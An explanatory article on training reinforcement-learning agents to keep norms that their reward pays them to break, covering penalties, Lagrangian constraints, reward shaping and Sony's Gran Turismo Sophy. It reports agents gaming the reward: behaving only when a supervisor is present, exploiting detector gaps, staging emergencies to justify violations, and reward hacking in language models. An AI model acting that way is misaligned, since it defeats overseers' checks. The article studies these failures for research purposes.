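# Training agents to follow norms in environments that reward breaking them

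## Environments that pay an agent to break a rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that seldom captures everything its designers care about. In some environments, the agent earns more reward by doing something its designers want to forbid. Teaching the agent to follow a norm there means getting it to give up reward. Designers also have to work out what the agent has learned, because an agent that breaks no rules in tests may have learned the rule itself, or only where and when it gets punished for breaking it.

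### Reward, policy and return

An agent deals with its environment one step at a time. It observes a state, which describes the situation (in Pac-Man, the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining dots). It chooses an action, such as moving left. The environment then gives it a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the total reward that a policy collects over an episode, for example one game. Most methods count later rewards for less:

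G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much as the same reward at the first step.

Training is the search for the policy with the highest average return. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the correction that the program makes after every step:

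Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term compares the old estimate with the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Early on, the agent acts largely at random to gather experience. Once the estimates settle, it takes the action with the highest estimate. The correction has no term for rules or fairness, so if eating a ghost adds 200 to r, the estimate for stepping onto the ghost rises, and the estimates for the moves that lead there then rise too.

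In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on small grid worlds written out as text. The training algorithm ran several attempts from the same start and reinforced those that scored better than the rest.

Deployment is the use of the agent after training. The policy usually stays fixed during deployment, and the agent may no longer receive the rewards and penalties used in training. Those penalties can influence a deployed agent only through the changes they made to its policy.

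### Enforced rules and breakable norms

A chess program cannot move a rook diagonally, because the software that runs the board accepts only legal moves. Multi-agent systems researchers call this regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes it as making some paths of behaviour inaccessible. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with regulated enforcement, under which an agent can violate a norm and may then face a sanction. If an agent plays only legal moves because the software blocks all others, its record is no evidence that it would follow a rule it could break.

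A norm, as the word is used from here on, is a rule about conduct that the agent is able to break and that the native objective rewards breaking. The native objective is the score or reward that the environment pays before anyone adds a norm to it. Five examples:

- In Pac-Man, a ghost that has turned blue is worth 200 points to a player who eats it, and the norm forbids eating it.
- In a car race, ramming a rival out of the way can gain a place, and the racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy did so in tests, according to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022).
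- In simulated air combat, a pilot program can win by flying straight at its opponent with guns firing, at the risk of a collision.
- In Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, a player can promise support to an ally and then invade the ally's territory.
- A sales agent that earns a commission can close more sales by telling customers that a product does things it does not do.

A designer can sometimes turn these norms into enforced rules, an approach called regimentation. For example, a shield, a separate program that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect, can stop Pac-Man from stepping onto a blue ghost. But regimentation only works if somebody can build the barrier, and it leaves no room for exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents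 in the built environment* (2026) explains that regimentation also has a physical limit. When a norm concerns the state of the world, a program can refuse to carry out a command that does not comply, but it cannot make the bad state impossible. In racing, software could refuse every command to steer into another car, and the two cars would still touch if the one in front braked a fraction of a second early.

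Many norms are also less precise than the rules of a game. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) points out that sportsmanship in racing, unlike the rules of chess or Go, depends on human stewards who watch replays and judge each contact in context. Someone has to define what counts as a violation before anyone can penalize it. Logicians call such a definition a constitutive norm, and they call a rule that obliges, permits or forbids a regulative norm. For example, "do not ram other cars" is a regulative norm, and "hitting a car from behind on a straight counts as ramming" is a constitutive one. If the definition leaves out some kinds of ramming, an agent can do them without breaking the rule.

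### The cost of compliance

How strongly an environment pulls against a norm depends on what the norm costs. Write J(π) for the average native return of a policy π. The cost of compliance is then

C = (highest J(π) among all policies) − (highest J(π) among policies that keep the norm)

C is never negative, because the policies that keep the norm are a subset of all policies. It is zero when at least one of the highest-scoring policies keeps the norm. If C is positive, perfect training on the native objective alone produces an agent that breaks the norm. This can also happen when C is zero, if a policy that breaks the norm ties for the top score.

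The formula assumes that some policy is certain to keep the norm, which may not be true in a game that involves chance. Pac-Man, for example, can get trapped between two edible ghosts and be able to escape only by eating one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) handles this by first selecting the policies with the lowest expected punishment for violations, then choosing the one among them that scores highest.

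Neufeld's test game is small enough to work through by hand. Pac-Man moves on a grid of five cells by three, with 11 dots, one ghost and one power pellet, which makes the ghost edible for a while. The scoring follows a version of Pac-Man common in teaching and research: 10 points a dot, 500 for eating every dot, minus 500 for being caught, minus 1 for each step and 200 for eating the ghost. A perfect game that spares the ghost brings in 110 points for the dots and 500 for the win, less 11 steps, which makes 599. A perfect game that includes the ghost brings in 799, less whatever extra steps the hunt takes. If the hunt takes k extra steps, then

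C = (799 − k) − 599 = 200 − k

as long as k is below 200. With the ghost close to Pac-Man's route, the norm costs about 200 points. If catching the ghost took 200 extra steps or more, the cost would be zero, and an agent could keep the norm simply by playing well.

Those figures compare two perfect games. The ghost moves at random, so real averages are lower, and Neufeld's results over 1,000 test games look rather different:

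| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the score alone | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Trained with a penalty for eating the ghost | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Trained with the penalty, plus a program that blocks forbidden moves | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The agent with the penalty scored only 8 points less than the unrestricted one. It ate 0.709 fewer ghosts a game, which lost it about 142 points. But its win rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, and since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, that gained it about 135. The agent in the last row even outscored the unrestricted agent. The unrestricted agent was free to make the same moves, so training on the score alone must have stopped short of the best policy. A gap in score between two trained agents therefore reflects both the norm and the quality of the training, and it can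 understate how much following the norm lowers the score.

Breaking the rule can earn more points in a full-sized maze. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses one with 97 dots and two power pellets, in which the player can eat each ghost twice. The paper gives the maximum score as 2,170 points if the player eats ghosts and 1,370 if it doesn't. The reward-seeking agent averaged 1,675.86 points, while an agent that had learned from demonstrations of ghost-free play averaged 1,268.52 and ate 0.03 ghosts a game. The gap between the agents is about 407 points, roughly half the 800-point difference between the maximum scores.

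### What an agent that breaks no rule may have learned

In their review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that most studies get an agent to accept such a loss by altering either its reward function or its policy. Suppose that after one of these changes, the agent plays a thousand test games without eating a ghost. It could have learned at least four things: to follow the norm itself, to avoid only what is penalized, to behave when an enforcer is present, or to be timid in general. The last three can amount to superficial compliance, which means keeping a norm only under the penalties, enforcer or situations met in training.

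A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when a person or program detects a violation. An agent may have learned very exactly which acts it covers or how large it is. Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for conduct that keeps the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose. In his example, Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except that he may eat an orange one right beside him in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns reward, so the agent gains by walking up to orange ghosts and creating the emergency. Developers can test whether an agent has learned the norm or only the limits of the penalty by using a case that the penalty misses but the norm plainly covers, such as an orange ghost that Pac-Man could easily have avoided.

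The test needs a prize larger than the penalty. Noothigattu and colleagues produced their demonstrations by training an agent with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost worth 200. An agent that only weighs the penalty against the reward should leave that ghost alone and go after one worth 1,500. A fixed policy cannot respond to a prize it cannot perceive, so the tester has to show the agent the new value or let training continue.

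Some agents learn to recognise when a rule is being enforced. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compare this problem to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test, and they built a small environment to isolate it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. It can take a shortcut across a marked tile. In half the episodes a supervisor is visibly present and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile; in the other half there is no penalty. The designers want the agent to take the longer route every time. They measure this with a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. In a later version of the task, from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that takes the shortcut unsupervised gets 47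 points of visible reward and 17 on the hidden score.

Removing the supervisor is an easier test for an agent that has never trained without one. Leike and colleagues give the agent experience both with and without the supervisor, so it can learn that the shortcut goes unpunished when the supervisor is absent. In *Parenting* (2019), the agent learned from human feedback with the supervisor always present, and the experimenters removed the supervisor only afterwards. The agent kept to its route in 96 of 100 trials, but it had never had a chance to learn that it could take the shortcut unpunished.

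Timidity is harder to spot because a timid agent passes all the tests so far. It does not exploit gaps, it ignores larger prizes, and it behaves no worse when nobody is watching. When Neufeld moved to a larger maze with two ghosts, one agent, trained to put the norm strictly before the score, stayed where it started for the whole game, where it could neither eat a ghost nor win. In a single-player game, evaluators can detect timidity by comparing the agent's score with the best score possible without violations. An agent that has learned only the norm should come close to that score, while a timid one falls far below it. In a game against rivals, evaluators can use a confident opponent that presses into space the agent is entitled to hold. A racing agent that has learned not to ram will keep its line, while one that has learned to avoid all contact will brake or pull over.

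The natural way to test whether an agent has learned the norm itself is to change its surroundings while keeping the rule in force. Leike and colleagues include a version of this test for a simple hazard. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and is then tested with the bridge moved by one cell. Passing is good evidence that the agent has learned the rule, but failure is ambiguous, since the agent may have lost the rule or may just be bad at the new map.

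What an agent can carry over also depends on what it can perceive. In the larger maze, Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, but the agent kept avoiding both and ate only 0.018 blue ghosts a game. Its description of the state counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. When the description had separate entries for blue and orange ghosts, the figure rose to 0.813. The first agent rarely ate orange ghosts (0.017 a game), but it could not represent a norm that treated the two colours differently.

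A model can score well by mistake. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether language models interfere with a tile that may shut them down. One model earned a high hidden score by walking straight onto the tile, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

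## Penalties and constraints

Most attempts to make an agent give up reward start with the reward function: Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 papers that change it, against eight that change the policy. The simplest change is a penalty:

r′ = r − λc

A penalty changes the reward at each step to r′ = r − λc, where r is the native reward, c is 1 if a detector registers a violation at that step and 0 otherwise, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. The agent then trains on r′ as it would have on r.

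### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a violation raises the agent's native return by g, and the detector catches it with probability p. On average the agent gains g − pλ by committing it. The violation pays whenever that amount is above zero, so the penalty deters it only if

λ > g / p

Eating a ghost in Pac-Man earns 200 points, so the penalty for eating one has to exceed 200 points if the detector catches every violation, 400 if it catches half, and 2,000 if it catches one in ten. The 1,000-point penalty that Noothigattu and colleagues used to produce their ghost-free demonstrations would have been enough with any detector that caught more than one violation in five.

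The gain g includes every effect of the violation on the return, such as the extra steps of a hunt, so it may be more or less than the points shown on the scoreboard. In a race, ramming a rival early on can earn reward for many laps, and a collision penalty of the kind Sony AI used for Gran Turismo Sophy has to outweigh all of it. Because of discounting, a delayed penalty must also be larger. If the penalty arrives 100 steps after the violation and the discount factor is 0.99, the break-even penalty for the ghost rises from 200 to about 546.

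An average detection rate can also be misleading. A detector that works only in the left half of the maze might catch half of all violations at first, so a penalty of 500 would look sufficient. But p is zero in the right half, so no penalty is large enough there. An agent that can see where it is will learn to spare ghosts on the left and eat them on the right. An agent in Leike and colleagues' gridworld can learn in the same way to take the forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor is away.

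Setting λ very high can make an agent timid, because detectors also raise false alarms. If the detector wrongly reports a violation in 3% of the cases where Pac-Man eats a dot near a ghost, a penalty of 400 deducts an average of 12 points for a dot worth 10, and he learns to leave those dots alone. With a penalty of 2,000, a false-alarm rate above 0.5% has the same effect.

### Whether a penalty can be more than a price

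If an agent breaks a norm whenever g is greater than pλ, it seems to treat the penalty as a price. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) defines a price as money paid for doing what is permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A price usually rises smoothly as someone buys more, while a sanction adds a sudden penalty at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. Cooter argues that because this jump is usually more than enough to deter most people, moderate changes in its size have little effect on what they do, but moving the line has a large effect.

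By that standard, a penalty can work as a sanction on a reinforcement learning agent. Suppose the penalty for eating a ghost is 1,000 points and detection is certain. Raising it to 1,100 would not change the best policy, but redefining the violation to exclude orange ghosts would change it considerably. If the penalty were 150, the agent would still gain 50 points by eating the ghost, so the penalty would work as a price. The same penalty can be a sanction against one violation and a price for a more profitable one.

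The formula cannot express that an act is wrong. Migotti (2024), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices, and rejects the argument that because both attach costs to actions, they are equivalent in practice. A person can understand a fine as a judgement on what they did, but the agent receives one number, r′, in which a penalty of 150 is indistinguishable from 150 points lost for any other reason. The penalty also doesn't depend on the agent's state of mind, which according to Cooter usually matters to the size of a sanction. In Neufeld's small maze, the one violation that got past the program that blocks forbidden moves happened by accident, when Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he ate the power pellet. A penalty function of the form λc gives the same penalty for that accident as for a deliberate hunt.

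Neufeld also trained agents with an added rule that permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. The detector then reported no violations, and the agents had the same record as the one trained on the score alone, so the penalty accounted for all of Pac-Man's restraint in this setup.

A well-known study of people suggests that a penalty can even make matters worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Some parents collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind with them. After four weeks the researchers introduced a fine of 10 shekels a child, under three dollars, at six randomly chosen centres for parents who came ten or more minutes late. They removed it at the start of week 17. The figures below are averages over the centres in each group:

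| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for the rise in lateness and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often. They may have learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Or parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness not to be abused, until the fine made it a service they could buy. Both explanations are consistent with lateness staying high after the fine was removed. The researchers accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

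The comparison with artificial agents fails at an important point. The parents already had some restraint, whether from fear of an unknown sanction or from consideration for the teacher, and the fine displaced it. An agent that starts with a random policy has no such restraint to lose. In fact, a larger penalty can never increase the number of detected violations under the best policy. Let A be the best policy under a penalty λ₁, and B the best under a larger penalty λ₂. Write J for a policy's native return and V for its average number of detected violations. Since each policy is at least as good as the other under its own penalty,

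J(A) − λ₁V(A) ≥ J(B) − λ₁V(B)

J(B) − λ₂V(B) ≥ J(A) − λ₂V(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the native returns gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(V(A) − V(B)) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, V(B) cannot be larger than V(A). The proof covers only detected violations. Undetected ones can increase, because a larger penalty may lead the agent to switch from a kind of violation the detector catches to one it misses.

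The day-care study may be a better guide to language models. They learn from human writing before reinforcement learning, so they may start with some restraint that a badly chosen incentive could displace.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers also often add rewards to an environment to help the agent learn faster. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

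Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. For a move from state s to state s′ the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This form of shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards cancel out except for the potential of the starting state, provided the potential at the end of the game is zero. The value of taking action a in state s therefore changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in that state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

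Potential-based shaping therefore cannot instil a norm that the native optimum breaks. Suppose a designer sets Φ to zero until Pac-Man eats a ghost and to −1,000 from then on, with no discounting. Pac-Man loses 1,000 points as soon as he eats the ghost, but he gets them back when the game ends and the potential returns to zero, so the ghost is still worth 200. The same holds for any other potential, because shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. An agent that complies with the norm still gives up as much reward as it would without shaping.

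Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form may change which policy is best, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Someone who only wants to speed up learning therefore has reason to be wary of such rewards, but a norm designer needs the best policy to change, and so has to use a penalty that the agent does not later get back. Shaping can still help once such a penalty is in place. For example, a potential that falls as a car approaches a barrier can give the agent negative feedback before it crashes.

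### Limits on violations

With a penalty, the designer has to guess λ and then see how many violations result. A constraint works the other way round: the designer sets a limit on violations, and the training program looks for the penalty that enforces it. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment, made up of its states, actions and rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c to each step and a budget d. The task is to find the policy with the highest J(π) among those that satisfy

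V(π) ≤ d

where V(π) is the average total cost of an episode. If c marks violations, V(π) is the average number of violations per episode.

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which goes through the following cycle many times:

1. The agent plays a batch of games with its current policy.
2. The program computes the average number of violations per game in that batch, Ĉ.
3. It adjusts the penalty: λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d), with λ never falling below zero. The number η sets how fast the penalty moves.
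4. The agent improves its policy on the reward r − λc.

So λ rises when the agent breaks the norm more often than the budget allows, and falls when it breaks it less often. Suppose the budget for the 200-point ghost is 0.1 ghosts a game and η = 100. For simplicity, assume also that detection is certain, that the agent adapts fully after each adjustment, and that it spares the ghost when the two choices are equally good. λ starts at zero, and the agent eats one ghost in every game. Each adjustment adds 100 × (1 − 0.1) = 90, so λ goes to 90, then 180, then 270. The penalty is now greater than the 200 points the ghost is worth, so the agent stops eating it. Each adjustment then subtracts 100 × 0.1 = 10. When λ reaches 190, the penalty is below 200 again, so the agent eats one ghost in every game of that batch and λ jumps to 280. From then on, the agent eats ghosts in one batch out of ten.

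The agent keeps to the budget exactly, but only on average over training. If the designer stops training when λ is 190, the finished agent eats a ghost in every game. Real programs use smaller steps and policies that change gradually, so the swings are milder. In this example, the method has found the break-even penalty of 200 points. A Lagrangian agent trains on the same kind of reward as an agent with a fixed penalty, and the method gives it no different reason to comply.

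### What a violation budget permits

A violation budget above zero allows the agent to break the norm. With a budget of 0.1 violations a game, Pac-Man can eat a ghost in one game in ten. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so the best policy within the budget will use all of it and earn an extra 20 points a game. The budget also does not control how the violations are spread. In the larger maze, where a player can eat up to four ghosts, an agent could eat all four in one game out of forty and stay within the same budget.

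*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) measured norm violations in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. One norm forbids killing passive creatures such as cows, which are easy food. The agent can grow plants instead, so a good score is possible without killing. An agent trained on the game's own reward killed a passive creature in 95% of episodes. A Lagrangian agent with a budget of half a killing per episode learned to use almost all of it, killing a passive creature in 48% of episodes.

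If the budget d is set to zero, the penalty λ can never fall, because Ĉ is never negative. When chance makes some violations unavoidable, as when two edible ghosts trap Pac-Man between them, λ keeps growing until it hits a cap or the agent stops doing anything that might lead to a violation.

Singh and colleagues tried applying the budget to each episode separately. Their agent receives credit for its game reward as long as its killings in that episode stay within a tolerance k, and almost none once it exceeds k. Write R for the episode's game reward and v for the number of killings. The agent then maximises the average of

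u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) R − v

where σ is a function that runs smoothly from 0 to 1. With k = 1, the multiplier on R is about 0.998 after one killing and 0.002 after two, so a second killing wipes out nearly everything the agent has earned in the episode, and good conduct in other episodes cannot make up for it. The best action now depends on what has already happened, which is why the agent also sees its running totals. The table compares this agent with a Lagrangian one and with one that trained on a fixed weighted sum of the game reward and the penalties, all with similar scores:

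| Training | Average game reward | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one killing in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weights | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The difference was larger under a second norm, which limits how much wood the agent may harvest. The agent with a per-episode budget broke this norm more than once in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent with the closest score. Giving a fixed-weight agent the same running totals did not reproduce the effect, so the effect came from changing what the agent maximises.

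A budget for each episode still permits violations, and the agent with k = 1 killed a creature in roughly half its episodes. Raising the tolerance to 2 and then 4 brought no extra game reward, but it increased the average number of killings in the worst tenth of episodes to 1.50 and then 2.10. Near-perfect compliance was possible with every kind of training, but the strictest agents lost 5 to 6 points of the unrestricted agent's 37, or about 16%.

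### Putting the norm before the score

Lexicographic methods compare actions by the norm first and use the score only to break ties, rather than trading violations against points. Neufeld used a version called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. For every action, the agent estimates the future score and the future punishment for violations. In each state, it compares actions by punishment first and then by score.

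Suppose Pac-Man can step onto a blue ghost (expected score 260, one expected violation), wait (60, none) or go round (95, none). The ranking compares expected violations first, which rules out the ghost, and then score, which puts going round above waiting. If a penalty were instead subtracted from the score, it would have to exceed 165 points to produce the same choice. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling it doubles every policy's expected punishment and leaves their order unchanged.

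The weakness of a strict ranking is that the agent will give up any amount of score to avoid the slightest chance of a violation. If going round carried a one-in-a-million risk of being forced into a ghost, Pac-Man would wait. This problem left Neufeld's agent sitting at its starting position in the larger maze. Small errors in the estimates can have the same effect as small risks. A designer could make the program ignore differences in expected punishment below some margin, but that margin would be another small budget for violations.

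The alternative is to keep the weighted sum and calculate a weight that is certain to be large enough. Neufeld draws on a method for this by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, from 2021. They proved that if some policy keeps the norm, there is a weight w such that every policy that maximises native return minus w times the violations keeps the norm and has the highest native return possible for a policy that does. To find the weight, they use an algorithm called Convex Hull Value Iteration, which works out which policies come out on top under each possible weight. Three invented policies for the small Pac-Man maze show the idea:

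| Policy | Native return | Ghosts per game | Extra points per ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never eats the ghost | 599 | 0 | – |
| Eats the ghost only when it is close | 694 | 0.5 | 190 |
| Always hunts the ghost | 749 | 1 | 150 |

With a penalty weight below 110, always hunting the ghost gives the highest total. Between 110 and 190, the best policy is to eat the ghost only when it is close. Above 190, it is best never to eat it. A designer who tested only the policy that always hunts might choose a weight of 160 and get an agent that still eats the ghost when it is close. The weight has to exceed the highest gain per violation from any way of breaking the norm, even one that yields few points overall.

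Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their approach in a "public civility game", which Vishwanath and colleagues describe. Rubbish blocks an agent's path to its goal, and the agent has to learn to detour to a bin instead of throwing the rubbish at the other agents. The calculation is feasible in a game of that size, but it needs a full model of the environment, and the number of policies to compare grows very quickly. For a racing simulator or a language model, designers therefore have to find the weight by trial and error.

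### When the measure of violations is wrong

All of these methods take c as given. If the detector misses some way of breaking the norm, p is zero for that violation and the break-even penalty g/p is infinite, so a larger λ, a budget of zero or a strict ranking will not help. These measures can do harm, because an agent barred from detected violations will look for the highest-scoring policy that remains, which may well be an undetected violation. Alcaraz describes an example of such norm avoidance, in which Pac-Man creates emergencies so that he is allowed to eat orange ghosts. Alcaraz also objects more generally that methods based on trial and error and penalties give no guarantee of what the system has learned.

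One reply is to define violations more carefully. In Neufeld's system, a theorem prover computes c from a set of written rules, which can include definitions, exceptions and priorities between norms. This makes it much easier to specify that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, or that one rule overrides another. But the system still fails on some ordinary norms. For example, a driver may be required to keep to the lane, and to go slowly if they do leave it. Neufeld shows that with rules of this kind the system punishes both violations equally. Leaving the lane slowly gets the same punishment as leaving it fast, so an agent that is going to leave anyway has no reason to slow down.

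Another response is to test the detector as thoroughly as the agent. Singh and colleagues noticed that Craftax's achievement record registers only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would look the same as one that killed one. They counted deaths directly instead, and checked that an agent that never attacked scored zero and one that always attacked scored high. Even so, their third norm, which forbids unprovoked attacks on hostile creatures, counts any kill from more than five tiles away as a violation, even when the agent is shooting back at an archer.

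Designers can also have a program learn the measure from examples, such as a trained classifier that sets the penalties in a text game or a monitor that flags a language model for cheating on a task. A learned measure avoids the gaps in a written definition but can fail on cases the examples don't cover. Singh and colleagues trained a small network to imitate their own rule for ranking episodes. For the norm on unprovoked attacks, none of the example episodes contained more than one violation, and the network ranked high-scoring episodes with three violations above high-scoring episodes with one.

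The same objection can fairly be made to every approach, since a shield needs a definition of the actions it blocks and a person who gives feedback has to recognise a violation. Penalties and constraints differ in that the agent trains against the measure for a long time, perhaps over a billion steps as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, so it has many chances to find gaps in the measure.

### How well constrained training keeps its limits

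Even with a correct measure, the limit in a constrained Markov decision process applies to an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on keeping an agent safe while it learns, bounds the expected cost of each policy its method tries but does not guarantee that every run will stay within the budget. Experimenters can only estimate that expected cost, using a limited number of test runs.

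Other researchers have begun to measure the worst episodes separately. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, average the cost of the worst 10% of episodes and call a policy tail-safe only if that average is within the budget. They applied this test to five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks to find policies that are safe on average but unsafe in their worst episodes. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses a similar measure during training, so that λ depends on the worst violations, such as a simulated robot's highest speeds, rather than on the average.

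Sometimes training fails to keep even the average cost within the limit. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained cars in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a standard Lagrangian method and a budget of 25 cost units per episode. On the hardest setting, with the densest traffic, the cars went over budget in 39.2% of test episodes, and the cost exceeded 100 in 31.6% of all test episodes. Since costs are never negative, the episodes above 100 alone put the average above 31, which is over the training budget.

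One difficulty is that the simulator registers a cost only when the car collides, so a car heading for a barrier gets no warning. Tetteh and Fleming added signals from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, such as a car about to crash. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell to 19.4% on the hardest setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest. In a separate racing simulation, they found no sign that the CLIP scores rose before a collision.

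Some of the improvement on the hardest setting may have come from agents attempting less. With the CLIP signals, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without them. The problem was clearer in the racing simulation, where none of the tested policies completed even one stage of the track, and those with lower costs had mostly driven a shorter distance.

Limits that hold in training can also fail in new conditions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight common algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. Policies that kept risk low for the patients they trained on often crossed the safety margins when treating new patients, although the rule was the same for both groups.

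## Racing: writing sportsmanship into a reward

Gran Turismo Sophy had to follow racing etiquette, which nobody had defined exactly, against people it had never raced in training. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how Sony AI trained the agent to do this against four of the world's best players in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation 4 racing simulation from Polyphony Digital. Ten times a second, the agent chooses how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to turn the wheel.

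### Blame depends on context

Human stewards judge contact in a race and can penalise a driver, whose car must then slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until it has served the penalty. They accept a small amount of accidental contact. Beyond that, the written rules are ambiguous, and the stewards consider the circumstances, such as how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. If a driver brakes slightly early for a corner and the car behind runs into him, the driver behind may get the penalty, even though the driver in front made the mistake.

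The agent has much less information. The game gives it the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby cars, and a flag that switches on when its car touches another. The flag is the same for a light brush as for a deliberate shove, and nothing in the data shows whether a steward would object. The penalties and constraints described earlier all rely on a count of violations, but Sony AI had only a count of contacts.

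### Rewards for speed and passing

The main reward is for progress, measured as the metres the car has advanced along the track's centre line since the last step. It drops to zero while the car is off the course, so that cutting a corner earns nothing directly. The car also receives smaller penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and, on two of the three tracks, sliding the tyres.

Progress alone did not produce a racer. When the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for passing:

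R(passing) = Σ (dᵢ − dᵢ′)

Here dᵢ is the distance in metres to rival i at one step, and dᵢ′ is the distance at the next. The distance is negative when the rival is behind, and the sum covers rivals up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Closing from 5 metres behind a rival to 3 metres behind earns 2 points before weighting. When a rival gains ground, the agent loses the same amount, so it has a reason to defend its position and cannot profit by letting a car through and passing it again.

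The native objective in racing rewards the agent for progress and for passing rivals. Neither reward depends on how the agent gains ground, so knocking a rival off the road earns as much as overtaking cleanly.

### From a timid agent to a reckless one

The first collision penalty was a fixed deduction for any contact, whoever caused it. In early tests against drivers at Polyphony Digital, Sony AI found that the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking around other cars and giving way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone.

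The team then tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it had caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, using the examples they had and conversations with stewards. Under every version, the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

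If a rule always blamed the car behind for a collision, for example, an agent could cut across a rival's path, get hit from behind and keep its position without a penalty.

Just over a week before the first public event, held on 2 July 2021, the team tested its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them aside and blocked too aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The drivers said these agents would be thrown out of the event for poor sportsmanship.

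### Three collision penalties

In the week that remained, the team changed the reward to combine a small penalty for every collision with larger ones for the clearest faults. The three terms, before weighting, are:

R(any collision) = −1 if the car touches any other car, and 0 otherwise

R(rear end) = −Σ cᵢaᵢ‖v − vᵢ‖²

R(unsporting) = −1 if the contact is of a kind the agent probably caused, and 0 otherwise

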